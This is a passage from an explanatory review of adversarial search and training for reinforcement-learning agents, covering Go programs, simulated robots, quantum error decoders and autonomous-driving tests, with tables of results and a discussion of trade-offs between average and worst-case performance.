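Other failures usually remain. Simulated robots, Go programs and several other systems learned to withstand the adversaries they trained against, but researchers who searched again often found new ways to defeat them. However, repeated retraining can make the remaining failures harder to find.

### Why a repair needs a new search

Repairing an agent by adversarial search takes three steps:

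1. Search for levels on which the agent fails.
2. Retrain the agent on those levels, usually mixed with ordinary ones.
3. Search again, this time against the retrained agent. If the search finds new failures, return to step 2.

Rerunning the old failures in place of step 3 takes less compute, but it only shows whether the agent has learned the levels it trained on. Suppose an agent gets lost in mazes with open rooms and in mazes with loops, and the search finds open rooms first because they are more common. After retraining on 1,000 mazes with open rooms, the agent solves all of them. It still gets lost in loops, but rerunning those mazes can't reveal this because none of them has a loop. A new search might find the loops, since open rooms no longer make the agent fail.

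For the same reason, replaying old failures exposed fewer faults than a new search in Biagiola and Tonella's experiments.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied a game where one simulated humanoid runs for a finish line and another tries to block it. They froze a runner that had trained for at least 680 million steps, then trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker never stood up. It lay in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact. This blocker won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. After the runner retrained against it, its win rate dropped to about 10%. But another blocker, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the first one originally had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner up.

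Ikeda (2025), in *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same loop on a neural network that detects errors in a quantum computer from a pattern of measurements. An adversary flipped bits in the pattern to make the network report an error that wasn't there. It succeeded 91.2% of the time, usually with a single flip. After the network was retrained, its success rate fell to 16.2%, but a new adversary found a different bit to exploit. Ikeda doesn't give the new adversary's overall success rate, so it's unclear how much of the weakness the retraining removed. Each pattern also has only eight bits, so flipping one may sometimes create a pattern for which "error" is the right answer.

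### Training against an adversary that pushes

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues made the adversary part of training. They reasoned that a difference between simulation and reality acts like an extra force on the robot. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, resembles a push against the direction of motion wherever the robot touches the ground. An agent that copes with well-aimed pushes might therefore cope with many differences its designers never listed.

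The agent and the adversary take turns learning, starting with the agent, and each one's policy stays fixed while the other learns. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. The researchers used five simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and hopping on one leg. In the hopping task, the adversary could push only on the robot's foot.

For each task, the researchers trained 50 agents with this method and 50 without an adversary, using different random seeds. They then froze the agents and trained a new adversary against them, which is the new search that step 3 requires. The agents from adversarial training performed better under these new attacks, and also when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction, which the adversary had never altered directly.

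These results show that the agents were more robust than ordinary ones, but they may still have had serious failures. The new adversaries were also similar to those in training, so the test could not reveal weaknesses to other kinds of disturbance.

The adversary's strength also matters. Pinto and colleagues note that very large forces can make learning unstable or the task impossible. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by adjusting the attack's strength to the situation so that the task stays solvable. The resulting agents were robust to a wide range of attack strengths and did better than agents trained against attacks of a fixed strength.

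### One adversary or several

An agent trained against a single adversary can adapt to that adversary instead of becoming robust in general. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to walk east in a side wind. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and may fall when the wind stops or comes from the south. If the adversary switches to the south, the robot can learn to lean the other way, and the two may keep switching back and forth. With several adversaries, some can blow from the north and others from the south, so the robot has to learn to walk in both winds.

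The researchers tested whether other failures remained by swapping adversaries between training runs. Each adversary added its own commands to the agent's, with up to a quarter of the agent's strength. Agents trained against one adversary earned high rewards against it but did very badly against adversaries from other runs. Agents trained against three, with one picked at random for each episode, generally still did well after the swap.

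Failing this test is strong evidence of overfitting, because the swapped adversary never trained against that agent. Passing is weaker evidence of robustness, since an adversary trained specifically against the finished agent might still defeat it. The results for three adversaries are also averages, which could hide one that does much better than the other two. Each of the three also gets only about a third of the training that a single adversary would, so they might be weaker.

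To check that the agents were more robust, the researchers tested them with eight new combinations of friction on different parts of the robot's body. The table shows average rewards over ten training runs.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
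| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Having several adversaries helped the hopper a lot and the half-cheetah somewhat, but made almost no difference to the ant. When total training was held constant, the hopper's robustness peaked at about three adversaries and then generally declined as more were added.

Domain randomization, which here meant training on random values of mass and friction, did best on two robots. It did worst on the half-cheetah, because the agent learned to do well at low friction and neglected the rest of the range. With a different friction range, it did best on the half-cheetah as well. Training against several adversaries gave more consistent results and didn't require anyone to choose such ranges.

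A single adversary helped less here than in Pinto and colleagues' experiments. In a separate test that varied mass and friction, it slightly lowered the hopper's reward. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the earlier method may have worked better because its designers carefully chose the joints where the adversary could push.

An agent can also forget how to handle earlier failures as it learns to handle new ones. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), researchers trained wind farm controllers in successive rounds against adversaries that falsified sensor readings. Tests against the adversaries from every round showed that the controller had to relearn important behaviours after the sixth round. Retesting agents on old failures is therefore still useful for detecting forgetting, alongside a search for new failures.

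### Three defences for Go programs

The most thorough test of repairs is *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). It started from the adversary mentioned earlier, which beats the Go program KataGo with a *cyclic attack*, capturing a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. It then tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program.

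KataGo's developer had already tried one of these defences, starting 0.08% of training games in December 2022, and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-built positions containing such rings. By December 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. But new adversaries found other versions of the cyclic attack, as well as an unrelated "gift attack" in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The developer added positions from these attacks to the training games, and the researchers then found another cyclic attack that beat the May 2024 version.

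The second defence was nine rounds of retraining. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final version lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts directly. The new program trained by playing against itself and reached the level of top human players.

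The table shows how often new adversaries won. "Visits" measures how far the defended program searches ahead before each move. For KataGo, 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work.

| Defence | New adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
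| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Separately trained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Final adversary from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
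| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences stopped new attacks, and the attacks often took little computation. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the program it beat. But retraining did make attacks harder. That adversary's win rate levelled off at 4% when the program used 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended KataGo at the same setting.

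The nine rounds also show that an unsuccessful search can make an agent look more robust than it is. In three rounds, the adversary did rather poorly against the KataGo version it had trained to beat, but the final adversary beat all of those versions. The researchers conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result in the strategy game StarCraft II. A defence based on retraining failed after the researchers changed the proportion of attackers and trained them again.

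### An opponent reacts, but a maze does not

Most of these adversaries act during the episode. A Go opponent can respond to each move, and Tseng and colleagues' adversaries could also use KataGo's network to predict its replies. A maze's walls stay fixed during the episode, so they can't move to block the agent if retraining changes its route. A repair might therefore last longer in mazes than in Go, although a new search can still find a maze that blocks the new route.

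Pinto and colleagues' adversary lies between these cases, because it chooses each push based on how the robot is moving. It could also ignore the robot and push in a fixed pattern, so an agent that does well against the best possible reactive adversary must do at least as well against any fixed pattern of pushes within the same limits. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, an agent that handles every fixed maze could still fail if someone moved the walls while it walked.

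New searches also take much less computation when the adversary only chooses levels. Uesato and colleagues' predictor typically needed only a few dozen episodes to find a humanoid's fall, whereas Gleave and colleagues trained each new blocker for 20 million steps. In the nine rounds of Go training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. A developer who searches over levels can run many more rounds and keep every failing level for later training. The stored levels serve much the same purpose as a population of adversaries, because an agent that forgets how to handle one kind of level will meet that kind again.

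A failure can also depend on the combination of level and opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a training method for two-player games that chooses the level and the opponent as a pair. Choosing them together could find an opponent that defeats the agent only on certain levels, which separate searches might miss.

### Why failures return

One possible reason is that the agent learns the specific cases it trains on. Agents that trained on ten mazes memorised them, and an agent that retrains on a few failures could do the same. The Go results fit this explanation. KataGo beat the versions of the cyclic attack it had trained against but lost to new ones. The versions differed in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, which hardly matters to a human player.

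Failures may also remain because the adversary explores too little, so whole types of failure never enter training. In support of this, Vinitsky and colleagues found that agents became more robust when they trained against three adversaries instead of one, with the same total amount of training. The researchers don't know why this worked. Several adversaries may cover more kinds of attack, or it may just be more likely that one of them is strong.

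Poor exploration can explain the gift attack, which was absent from KataGo's training until the researchers discovered it. They found it by starting from an early version of the original adversary, to encourage exploration. Poor exploration is less convincing as an explanation for the return of cyclic attacks, because KataGo had trained on many examples of those.

The new search can also explore too little, which makes a repair look better than it is. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) notes that an attack search from one random starting point can underestimate the worst case. The researchers therefore searched from five starting points and reported the agents' lowest success rate. Their ranking of the training methods stayed the same.

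A third possible reason is that the network can't represent the general rule. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn to judge whether stones are safe by checking small areas, and that this method fails for large groups. Convolution can't be the only cause, because the vision transformer program doesn't use it and had the same weakness. That program lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because an opponent that is equally strong and chooses moves in the same way may do little to make a program explore unusual positions. They haven't tested this, and they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

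The experiments don't show whether KataGo's network is unable to learn the general rule or just hasn't seen enough varied examples, because in either case it would beat old attacks and lose to new variants. To tell these apart, researchers could retrain the same network on more and more types of attack, testing it each time on types left out of training. If it got better against the types it hadn't seen, a lack of variety was at least part of the problem. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, but finding that many would take far more computation.

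A developer can run a small version of this test on levels by leaving some of the failed levels out of retraining. If the agent then solves the retrained levels but still fails the levels left out, it has learned specific cases. If it solves both, it has learned something more general about that type of failure, but the developer still needs a new search to find other types.

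## Does training on hard levels harm behaviour on ordinary ones?

Training on hard levels can harm behaviour on ordinary ones, but it often doesn't. An adversary changes how often things happen in training, so an agent that has to guess may learn the wrong odds. Developers can correct these if they know the true odds. The agent may also become too cautious, giving up return on common levels to avoid disaster on rare ones. In simulated control, some methods raise worst-case return but lower average return, though in many tasks the same method improves both.

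### When the agent has to guess

Suppose an agent reaches two closed doors and has time to open only one. In deployment, the goal is behind the left door in 80% of levels, so the agent should always go left. But an agent that always goes left has high regret whenever the goal is on the right, so an adversary that maximises regret will present more of those levels. At equilibrium, each door is correct half the time, as in the earlier T-shaped maze example.

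Now suppose the floor also has scratches, in front of the correct door in two thirds of levels and in front of the wrong door in the rest. The table shows how often each policy finds the goal.

| Policy | Training, goal on the left 50% of the time | Deployment, goal on the left 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 50% | 80% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always go right | 50% | 20% |
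| Follow the scratches | 67% | 67% |

Without the scratches, training gives the agent no reason to prefer the left door, so it could end up with any of the first three policies. With the scratches, it learns to follow them, which is the best policy in training but not in deployment. In deployment, the goal is on the left two-thirds of the time even when the scratches are on the right.

The odds matter only because the goal is hidden. If the doors were made of glass, the agent would walk to the goal however often it was on each side. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) show that changing the odds leaves the best policy unchanged if the agent can work out the hidden settings from what it has observed and training includes every level that can occur in deployment. Their main example of a hidden setting is black ice, which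 a self-driving car can't see in advance. If an adversary keeps choosing icy roads, the car may learn to drive slowly even in good weather.

### Correcting the odds

The simplest remedy is to let the adversary choose everything except the hidden settings, which the program draws at their true frequencies. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. They tested it in a game where the agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple was correct in 70% of levels and earned a reward of 3, while the banana was correct in the rest and earned 10. The banana was therefore the better guess, with an expected return of 3.0 compared with 2.1 for the apple.

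Robust replay, which trains on stored high-regret levels, did worst because its adversary kept switching which fruit was usually correct. Random training used the true odds, but its agents struggled to get through the rooms, and their average return levelled off around 1.0. Naive grounding still let the adversary adjust the number of rooms to suit the agent, and the resulting agents solved more complex layouts.

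Naive grounding has a drawback when the hidden setting affects the whole episode. If ice is rare, the car gets little practice at driving on it, and the adversary can't provide more. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed SAMPLR, which lets the adversary choose icy roads but corrects what the agent learns from them:

1. Replay a high-regret level, such as a road with a lot of ice.
2. At each step, calculate how likely each hidden setting is, given its true frequency and what the agent has observed so far.
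3. Draw the hidden settings from these probabilities, and put a second simulator in the same situation with those settings.
4. Apply the agent's action in the second simulator, and train the agent on the resulting reward and next state.

The first simulator continues with the original level, so the agent still gets into unusual situations. In the example of the doors without scratches, even if the adversary always put the goal on the right, going left would still earn the agent an average of 0.8 in training, because the second simulator would put the goal on the left 80% of the time.

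In symbols, training maximises

E[U(π|τ)], with τ drawn from D,

where τ is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and U is its expected return from then on under the true frequencies. The adversary controls D, the distribution of situations the agent gets into, but not U. Jiang and colleagues prove that if a policy is within ε of the best possible on the levels with the highest regret, it is within ε on every level that can occur, however rare. Regret here compares the agent with a policy that also has to guess, so the unavoidable regret in the T-shaped mazes disappears.

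SAMPLR was tested in a racing game with invisible ice, on Formula 1 tracks longer and more complex than the training tracks. The table shows average returns over ten training runs. In the first row, ice follows its true distribution and covers about 6% of the track on average.

| Ice on the track | Random levels | Robust replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
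| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did better than the other methods on icy tracks and almost as well in ordinary conditions. Robust replay did worst in every comparison because it had shown the agent less ice than random training did, not because it had made the agent too cautious. It probably favoured ice-free tracks because returns are higher there, which leaves more room for regret. An adversary can therefore reduce an agent's exposure to a rare hazard instead of increasing it.

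SAMPLR needs a simulator that can reset to an exact state. It also needs the true frequencies of the hidden settings, or an estimate of them, which is awkward because developers often use minimax regret when they don't know the frequencies. But it needs frequencies only for the hidden settings, and developers may have those even when they lack others. For example, a car company might have good records of how often roads freeze without knowing which road layouts its cars will drive on.

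### Staying close to a reference set

A developer who doesn't know the true frequencies may still have examples of ordinary levels. DRED, Garcin and colleagues' method for adding generated levels to a starting set, uses such examples to keep training realistic. In their grid task, the agent sees only adjacent squares and has to find a hidden goal. Moss is more common near the goal and lava farther away, so the agent should follow the moss. An adversary that edits levels freely can put moss and lava anywhere, so following the moss no longer helps.

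DRED started with 512 reference levels. Its generator compressed pairs of these levels into short lists of numbers, blended the two lists in each pair, and turned the results into new levels. The agent trained only on reference levels at first, and the share of generated levels then rose gradually.

DRED's lead over other methods was larger on unusual levels than on the ordinary new levels in the earlier comparison. On 448 edge cases that would almost never appear in the reference set, it solved twice as many levels as the next best method, domain randomization. On levels with nine times the area of the training levels, it solved three times as many as its closest competitor. All these test levels kept the same relationship between moss, lava and the goal, so the results don't show how the agent would perform if that relationship changed.

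Much of the benefit came from continuing to train on reference levels. When the researchers replaced the generator with ACCEL's random edits but kept the gradual schedule, this version came second only to DRED on every test set. A version of ACCEL that started with the same 512 levels but didn't use the schedule did significantly worse.

Garcin and colleagues also propose a way to detect this kind of harm without new test levels. They take the agent's average return on levels drawn by the adversary and subtract its average return on levels drawn uniformly from the original training set. A large difference means the agent has adapted to the adversary's mix at the expense of the original one. This happened in the Procgen game Miner, where adding training levels then stopped improving test scores.

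### The trade between average and worst-case return

Researchers have measured the harm from worst-case training most directly in simulated robots, where one policy has to cope with a range of masses and friction levels. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, introduced M2TD3, which trains a neural network to predict the return from the robot's state, its action and the physical settings. The agent changes its policy to raise the predicted return, while the adversary changes the settings to lower it. In the standard version, the adversary keeps five candidates for the worst settings, because a single candidate can get stuck on settings that are bad but not the worst.

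The researchers compared M2TD3 with domain randomization on 19 tasks, varying one to three settings in each. They tested every agent on a grid of ten values per setting. The table gives the returns on five of the tasks, averaged over ten training runs.

| Task and number of settings | Worst case, M2TD3 | Worst case, domain randomization | Average, M2TD3 | Average, domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
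| Ant, 2 | 4,130 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| Inverted pendulum, 2 | 356 | 57 | 613 | 918 |
| Hopper, 2 | 533 | 468 | 2,510 | 1,890 |
| Walker, 2 | 3,140 | 2,310 | 4,720 | 4,540 |
| Small HalfCheetah, 1 | 5,270 | 6,760 | 6,000 | 8,110 |

On the ant task, M2TD3's average return was 14% lower than domain randomization's, but its worst-case return was 2.5 times as high. Only 7 of the 19 tasks showed this kind of trade-off. M2TD3 did better on both measures in six tasks, and domain randomization did better on both in the other six, though some of the differences are within the margin of error. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that domain randomization sometimes achieves a higher worst-case return because optimising for the worst case is less stable than optimising for the average.

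Agents also perform worse when the adversary has more power than the real world does. Tanabe and colleagues compared two methods with the same basic learning algorithm. In one, the adversary had to keep the settings fixed for the whole episode, while in the other it could pick the worst settings at every step. On the ant task with two settings, training against the second adversary lowered the average return from 3,030 to 1,860 and even lowered the worst-case return from 950 to −250, because the agent had prepared for changes that never happened in the test.

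### Combining specialists

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, avoid training one policy against a moving adversary. Their method, IWOCS, builds up a set of specialists:

1. Train an agent on one choice of physical settings.
2. Search for the settings on which the current combined policy does worst.
3. Train a new specialist on those settings and add it to the set.
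4. Repeat until the worst return the search finds matches the return the combined policy predicts.

At each step of an episode, the combined policy follows the specialist that predicts the lowest return, in effect assuming the worst of the known cases. If no specialist has enough experience of the situation, the combined policy uses a policy trained with domain randomization.

The researchers tested IWOCS on 11 of the tasks from the M2TD3 study. They scored each method by its improvement over an agent trained only on the default settings, divided by M2TD3's improvement over the same agent.

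| Method | Worst-case score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| IWOCS | 1.88 | 3.01 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Domain randomization | 0.70 | 1.21 |

M2TD3's average score is below 1 because it had a lower average return than the ordinary agent on three tasks. IWOCS's worst-case lead depends heavily on the two hopper tasks, where it scored 6.34 and 4.64. Without them, its worst-case score is about 1.08, close to M2TD3's.

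IWOCS had a higher average return than both M2TD3 and domain randomization on all nine tasks that didn't involve the ant. Zouitine and colleagues think this is partly because the combined policy falls back on domain randomization in unfamiliar situations. If so, a developer can limit how much worst-case training harms ordinary performance by having the agent act cautiously only when the situation resembles a known bad case.

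### Recent results

Methods from 2025 and 2026 have reduced the trade-off further. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its method, AD-RRL, outperformed both domain randomization and M2TD3 in most environments when the researchers changed the physics after training.

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, limit how far the adversary can move from ordinary conditions. Their method, RAPO, trains on a set of simulators with different physical settings. If ρₖ is the original probability of simulator k and hₖ is the agent's predicted return there, the adversary makes the new probability proportional to

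ρₖ · exp(−β·hₖ).

A larger β puts more weight on simulators where the agent does badly, and a fixed budget limits how far the new probabilities can differ from the originals. A second budget, ε, limits how much the adversary can favour bad outcomes within an episode. The upper bound on the loss of ordinary performance grows with the square root of ε, so quadrupling ε doubles the bound.

RAPO was tested on a simulated drone carrying a weight on a cable. In the changed conditions, the weight was at least twice as heavy as in ordinary ones, the cable was at least twice as long, and the random disturbances were up to twice as strong. EPOpt, one of the methods compared with RAPO, trains on the worst share of simulated episodes. The errors in the table cover only flights that didn't crash.

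| Method | Error, ordinary conditions | Error, changed conditions | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| Adversary that applies forces | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

EPOpt and the force adversary made ordinary flight less accurate, whereas RAPO increased the error by only 0.1 cm. The crash figures come from 20 episodes, so RAPO's true crash rate could be as high as about 14%.

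In the broadest comparison, *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 robust methods and 6 standard ones under 220 kinds of change. On a scale where two fixed reference returns are set to 0 and 100, the robust methods beat the standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes, but by only 5.1 under the most severe. Domain randomization combined with a standard algorithm did best when the physics changed, so a developer should try it before trying a more complex adversary.

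### Training against small changes in images

Korkmaz found a different kind of harm in Atari games, using agents trained by two methods to keep choosing the same action when an attacker changed the image very slightly. Korkmaz altered the images in more natural ways, such as changing the brightness or rotating them a little. Over a range of brightness changes, the specially trained agents lost nearly all their score, while an ordinary agent lost almost nothing.

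The results at fixed strengths are more mixed. In the game BankHeist, blurring the image lowered the score of one of the specially trained agents by 0.3% and that of the ordinary agent by 98%. Most of the other changes made every agent fail almost completely, so those results are little help in judging which training method is better. The claim that ordinary agents are more robust is therefore based mainly on the tests that varied the strength of each change.

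These findings don't directly show whether training on hard levels is harmful. An attack on the image leaves the game unchanged, so the right action stays the same and the agent learns to ignore the altered pixels. A new level often requires a different action, so the agent has to notice what changed and respond to it. The attacks used in training were also tiny and mostly affected fine detail, whereas a change in brightness affects the whole image. An adversary that chooses levels could also choose their brightness.

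But the results show that robustness to one kind of change may not extend to others. A robot trained against an adversary that controls friction may be no better at coping with a dirty camera, and could be worse. Developers should test agents on changes that the adversary couldn't make in training, as well as those it could.

### When worst-case training is worth its cost

The ant results give a rough idea of the break-even point. M2TD3 earned 880 less than domain randomization on average, but at least 2,490 more on the settings where domain randomization did worst. If a share w of episodes takes place on those settings and the rest are typical, M2TD3 earns more overall once

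2,490·w > 880·(1 − w),

which means w above about 26%. If the bad settings are rarer and a failure costs only the lost reward, domain randomization is the better choice.

The threshold is much lower when a failure does damage that the reward leaves out. Suppose that failing on those settings breaks a robot, which is as bad as losing 100,000 units of return, and that only M2TD3 avoids the failure. M2TD3 is then worth using if such settings come up in more than about 0.9% of episodes. A developer who can't tell whether the true share is 0.1% or 10% has good reason to accept a 14% lower average return to guard against the failure, particularly if the robot will work near people.

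The range of settings must also be realistic. IWOCS did poorly on the ant, probably because the range included almost zero mass and friction, which made the robot's movements chaotic. No real robot is nearly weightless, so training for that case wastes effort and may make the agent worse in conditions it will meet. Before training against the worst case, a developer should check the levels the adversary chooses and remove any that could never occur.

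## Do the findings carry over to vehicles, robots and language-model agents?

The main findings carry over to vehicles and robots, but it is less certain that they carry over to language-model agents. Adversarial search has exposed failures in driving software, a walking robot and a robot arm, and retraining fixed some of those failures. In one driving study, agents that trained in adversarial traffic also crashed less in ordinary traffic. But most of these results come from simulation, and the tests on real machines were small.

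Checking that a level is fair is easy in a maze but much harder in a driving simulation. An adversary that controls the traffic can cause a crash that no driver could have avoided, or one that would never happen in real traffic. Somebody has to check that each level is realistic and solvable, and that the program scores it correctly.

### Making traffic dangerous but plausible

In driving, a level consists of a road map, the vehicles' starting positions and the movements of everyone else on the road. If the adversary controls those movements freely, it can ram the agent's car. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) limited the adversary to movements a real driver might make.

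They started with 500 traffic scenes recorded on real roads, each nine seconds long. Their method, closed-loop adversarial training (CAT), keeps the first second of a scene and rewrites the other eight for one vehicle, the opponent:

1. A neural network trained to predict traffic proposes 32 paths that the opponent might take, and gives each a probability.
2. The program compares each path with the agent's last five drives through the same scene, to see whether the two vehicles would collide.
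3. It picks the path with the highest value of

P(path) · Σ P(drive) · C(path, drive),

where the sum runs over the five drives. C is 0 if the vehicles never touch. If they first touch at time step k, C is 0.99ᵏ, so later collisions count for less.

Suppose the five drives count equally and all the collisions happen early. A path that has a probability of 10% and hits the agent in one drive scores about 0.02. A path that has a probability of 1% and hits the agent in all five scores about 0.01, so CAT picks the first, more natural path.

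An agent trained on recorded traffic crashed in 14% of 100 test scenes in their original form and in 69% after CAT rewrote them. STRIVE, an earlier method, made the same agent crash in 66%, but took about two and a half minutes to rewrite each scene. CAT took about three seconds, which makes it practical to generate new scenes throughout training.

Nobody inspects the scenes one by one, so the traffic predictor serves as the check on realism. But the opponent follows its path whatever the agent does, whereas a real driver would often brake or swerve. The formula also doesn't rule out crashes that no driver could have avoided.

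### Crash rates after adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues trained agents in four ways on 400 of the scenes and tested them on the other 100. For the adversarial test, they ran CAT again on each trained agent, so each faced attacks designed for it.

| Traffic in training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 19.89% | 43.33% | 72.91% |
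| Attacks from handwritten rules | 15.61% | 30.31% | 62.42% |
| Attacks generated once, before training | 17.15% | 36.96% | 68.89% |
| CAT | 13.43% | 28.15% | 72.47% |

CAT cut crashes by about a third in both tests compared with training on recorded traffic, and the agents got almost as far along their routes, so training on hard levels didn't harm ordinary driving here. The handwritten attacks also reduced crashes, but they made the agents so cautious that they completed less of the route. Attacks generated before training helped less than CAT's, which changed as the agent learned.

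Agents still crashed in 28% of the adversarial scenes. This fits the earlier finding that a new search usually finds more failures after retraining, although some of the crashes may have been unavoidable. The adversary controlled only one vehicle and never a pedestrian or cyclist, so the test did not measure weaknesses to either. Even the best agents crashed in more than one in eight recorded scenes, so these research agents were far from fit for public roads.

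### Testing a real car in virtual traffic

Henry Liu, Shuo Feng and their colleagues have tested real cars against adversarial traffic. The University of Michigan's press release *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes their study, which appeared in *Nature*. The car drives on a test track and reacts to virtual vehicles, so a collision damages nothing.

Neural networks control the virtual vehicles and learn to make dangerous manoeuvres. They learn little about this from long stretches of ordinary driving, so the researchers cut those stretches from the training data and kept the moments that require a reaction, such as another driver running a red light. The university says the method reduces the miles needed for testing by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, but the headline of its press release gives a factor of 1,000.

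The group described a later version in more detail. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, began with a simulation of ordinary traffic in which drivers occasionally fail to notice a vehicle, a light or a sign. An adversary then intervenes throughout the drive:

1. For each nearby vehicle, it lists the manoeuvres the vehicle could make next. It multiplies the natural probability of each by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash.
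2. It adds up these products for each vehicle and picks the vehicle with the highest total.
3. It makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres up to 3,000 times as likely, and leaves the other vehicles alone.

Importance sampling then corrects the crash rate for this bias. The researchers capped the raised probabilities at 10% for collisions at intersections and 1% elsewhere, because otherwise most of the crashes would have been at intersections.

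The estimated chance of a crash comes from a model of human drivers, used in place of the car under test. If the car has a weakness that human drivers don't, the adversary may not target it. Failure predictors have the same problem when an agent fails in new ways.

### What the test found

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It is built from separate modules rather than trained as a single policy by reinforcement learning, but their method works on any system because it uses only the car's behaviour. From about 3,500 simulated laps of a test track, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver.

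The test also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. At one small roundabout, the car got stuck if another vehicle edged into its path at a particular relative position. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. In another case, the car stopped in the middle of an intersection because it predicted that a vehicle facing a red light would keep going.

Autoware's crash rate is easy to measure because it is high. Ordinary random testing would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, compared with about 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. The estimate also covers only part of the system, because the researchers gave Autoware the true positions of the other vehicles instead of making it detect them. Laps on which the car got stuck didn't count towards the crash rate.

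To check realism, the researchers compared their ordinary simulated traffic with five years of crash records from Michigan. The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records, and the mix of crash types and locations was similar. However, the researchers had used the same records to set how often the virtual drivers make mistakes, which weakens this evidence. They had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

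### Leaving out crashes that nobody could avoid

A second test in the same study does check solvability. It covers 14 common situations, such as a vehicle cutting in or a pedestrian crossing the road. For each version of a situation, the researchers calculated how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a crash, and compared this with how hard people brake in recorded traffic. They had 11,701 real examples of vehicles cutting in. They left out versions that required harder braking than any recorded driver had managed, and those that were trivially easy.

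This calculation does for a simple traffic scene what a path search does for a maze. It depends on the other vehicle moving in a fixed way, so it would be much harder to apply to a town full of vehicles that react to one another.

Autoware avoided a collision in every version of 6 of the 14 situations. It failed 26 of the 33 versions in which a pedestrian crossed the road outside a crosswalk. In one of these, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start and the researchers rated the risk as low, but the car braked late and too gently. People routinely avoid such collisions, so this is a fault in the car.

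The tests on real cars were demonstrations. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software passed all ten tests, five with an oncoming dummy car turning across its path and five with a dummy child stepping into the road, both carried on low robotic platforms. Even if the ten tests had been a random sample, ten passes would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 26%. A Lincoln running Autoware drove several laps among virtual vehicles and had the same kinds of crashes as in simulation. Liu and colleagues don't report its crash rate, so the study doesn't show how closely the simulated rate matches the real one.

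### Video models as driving simulators

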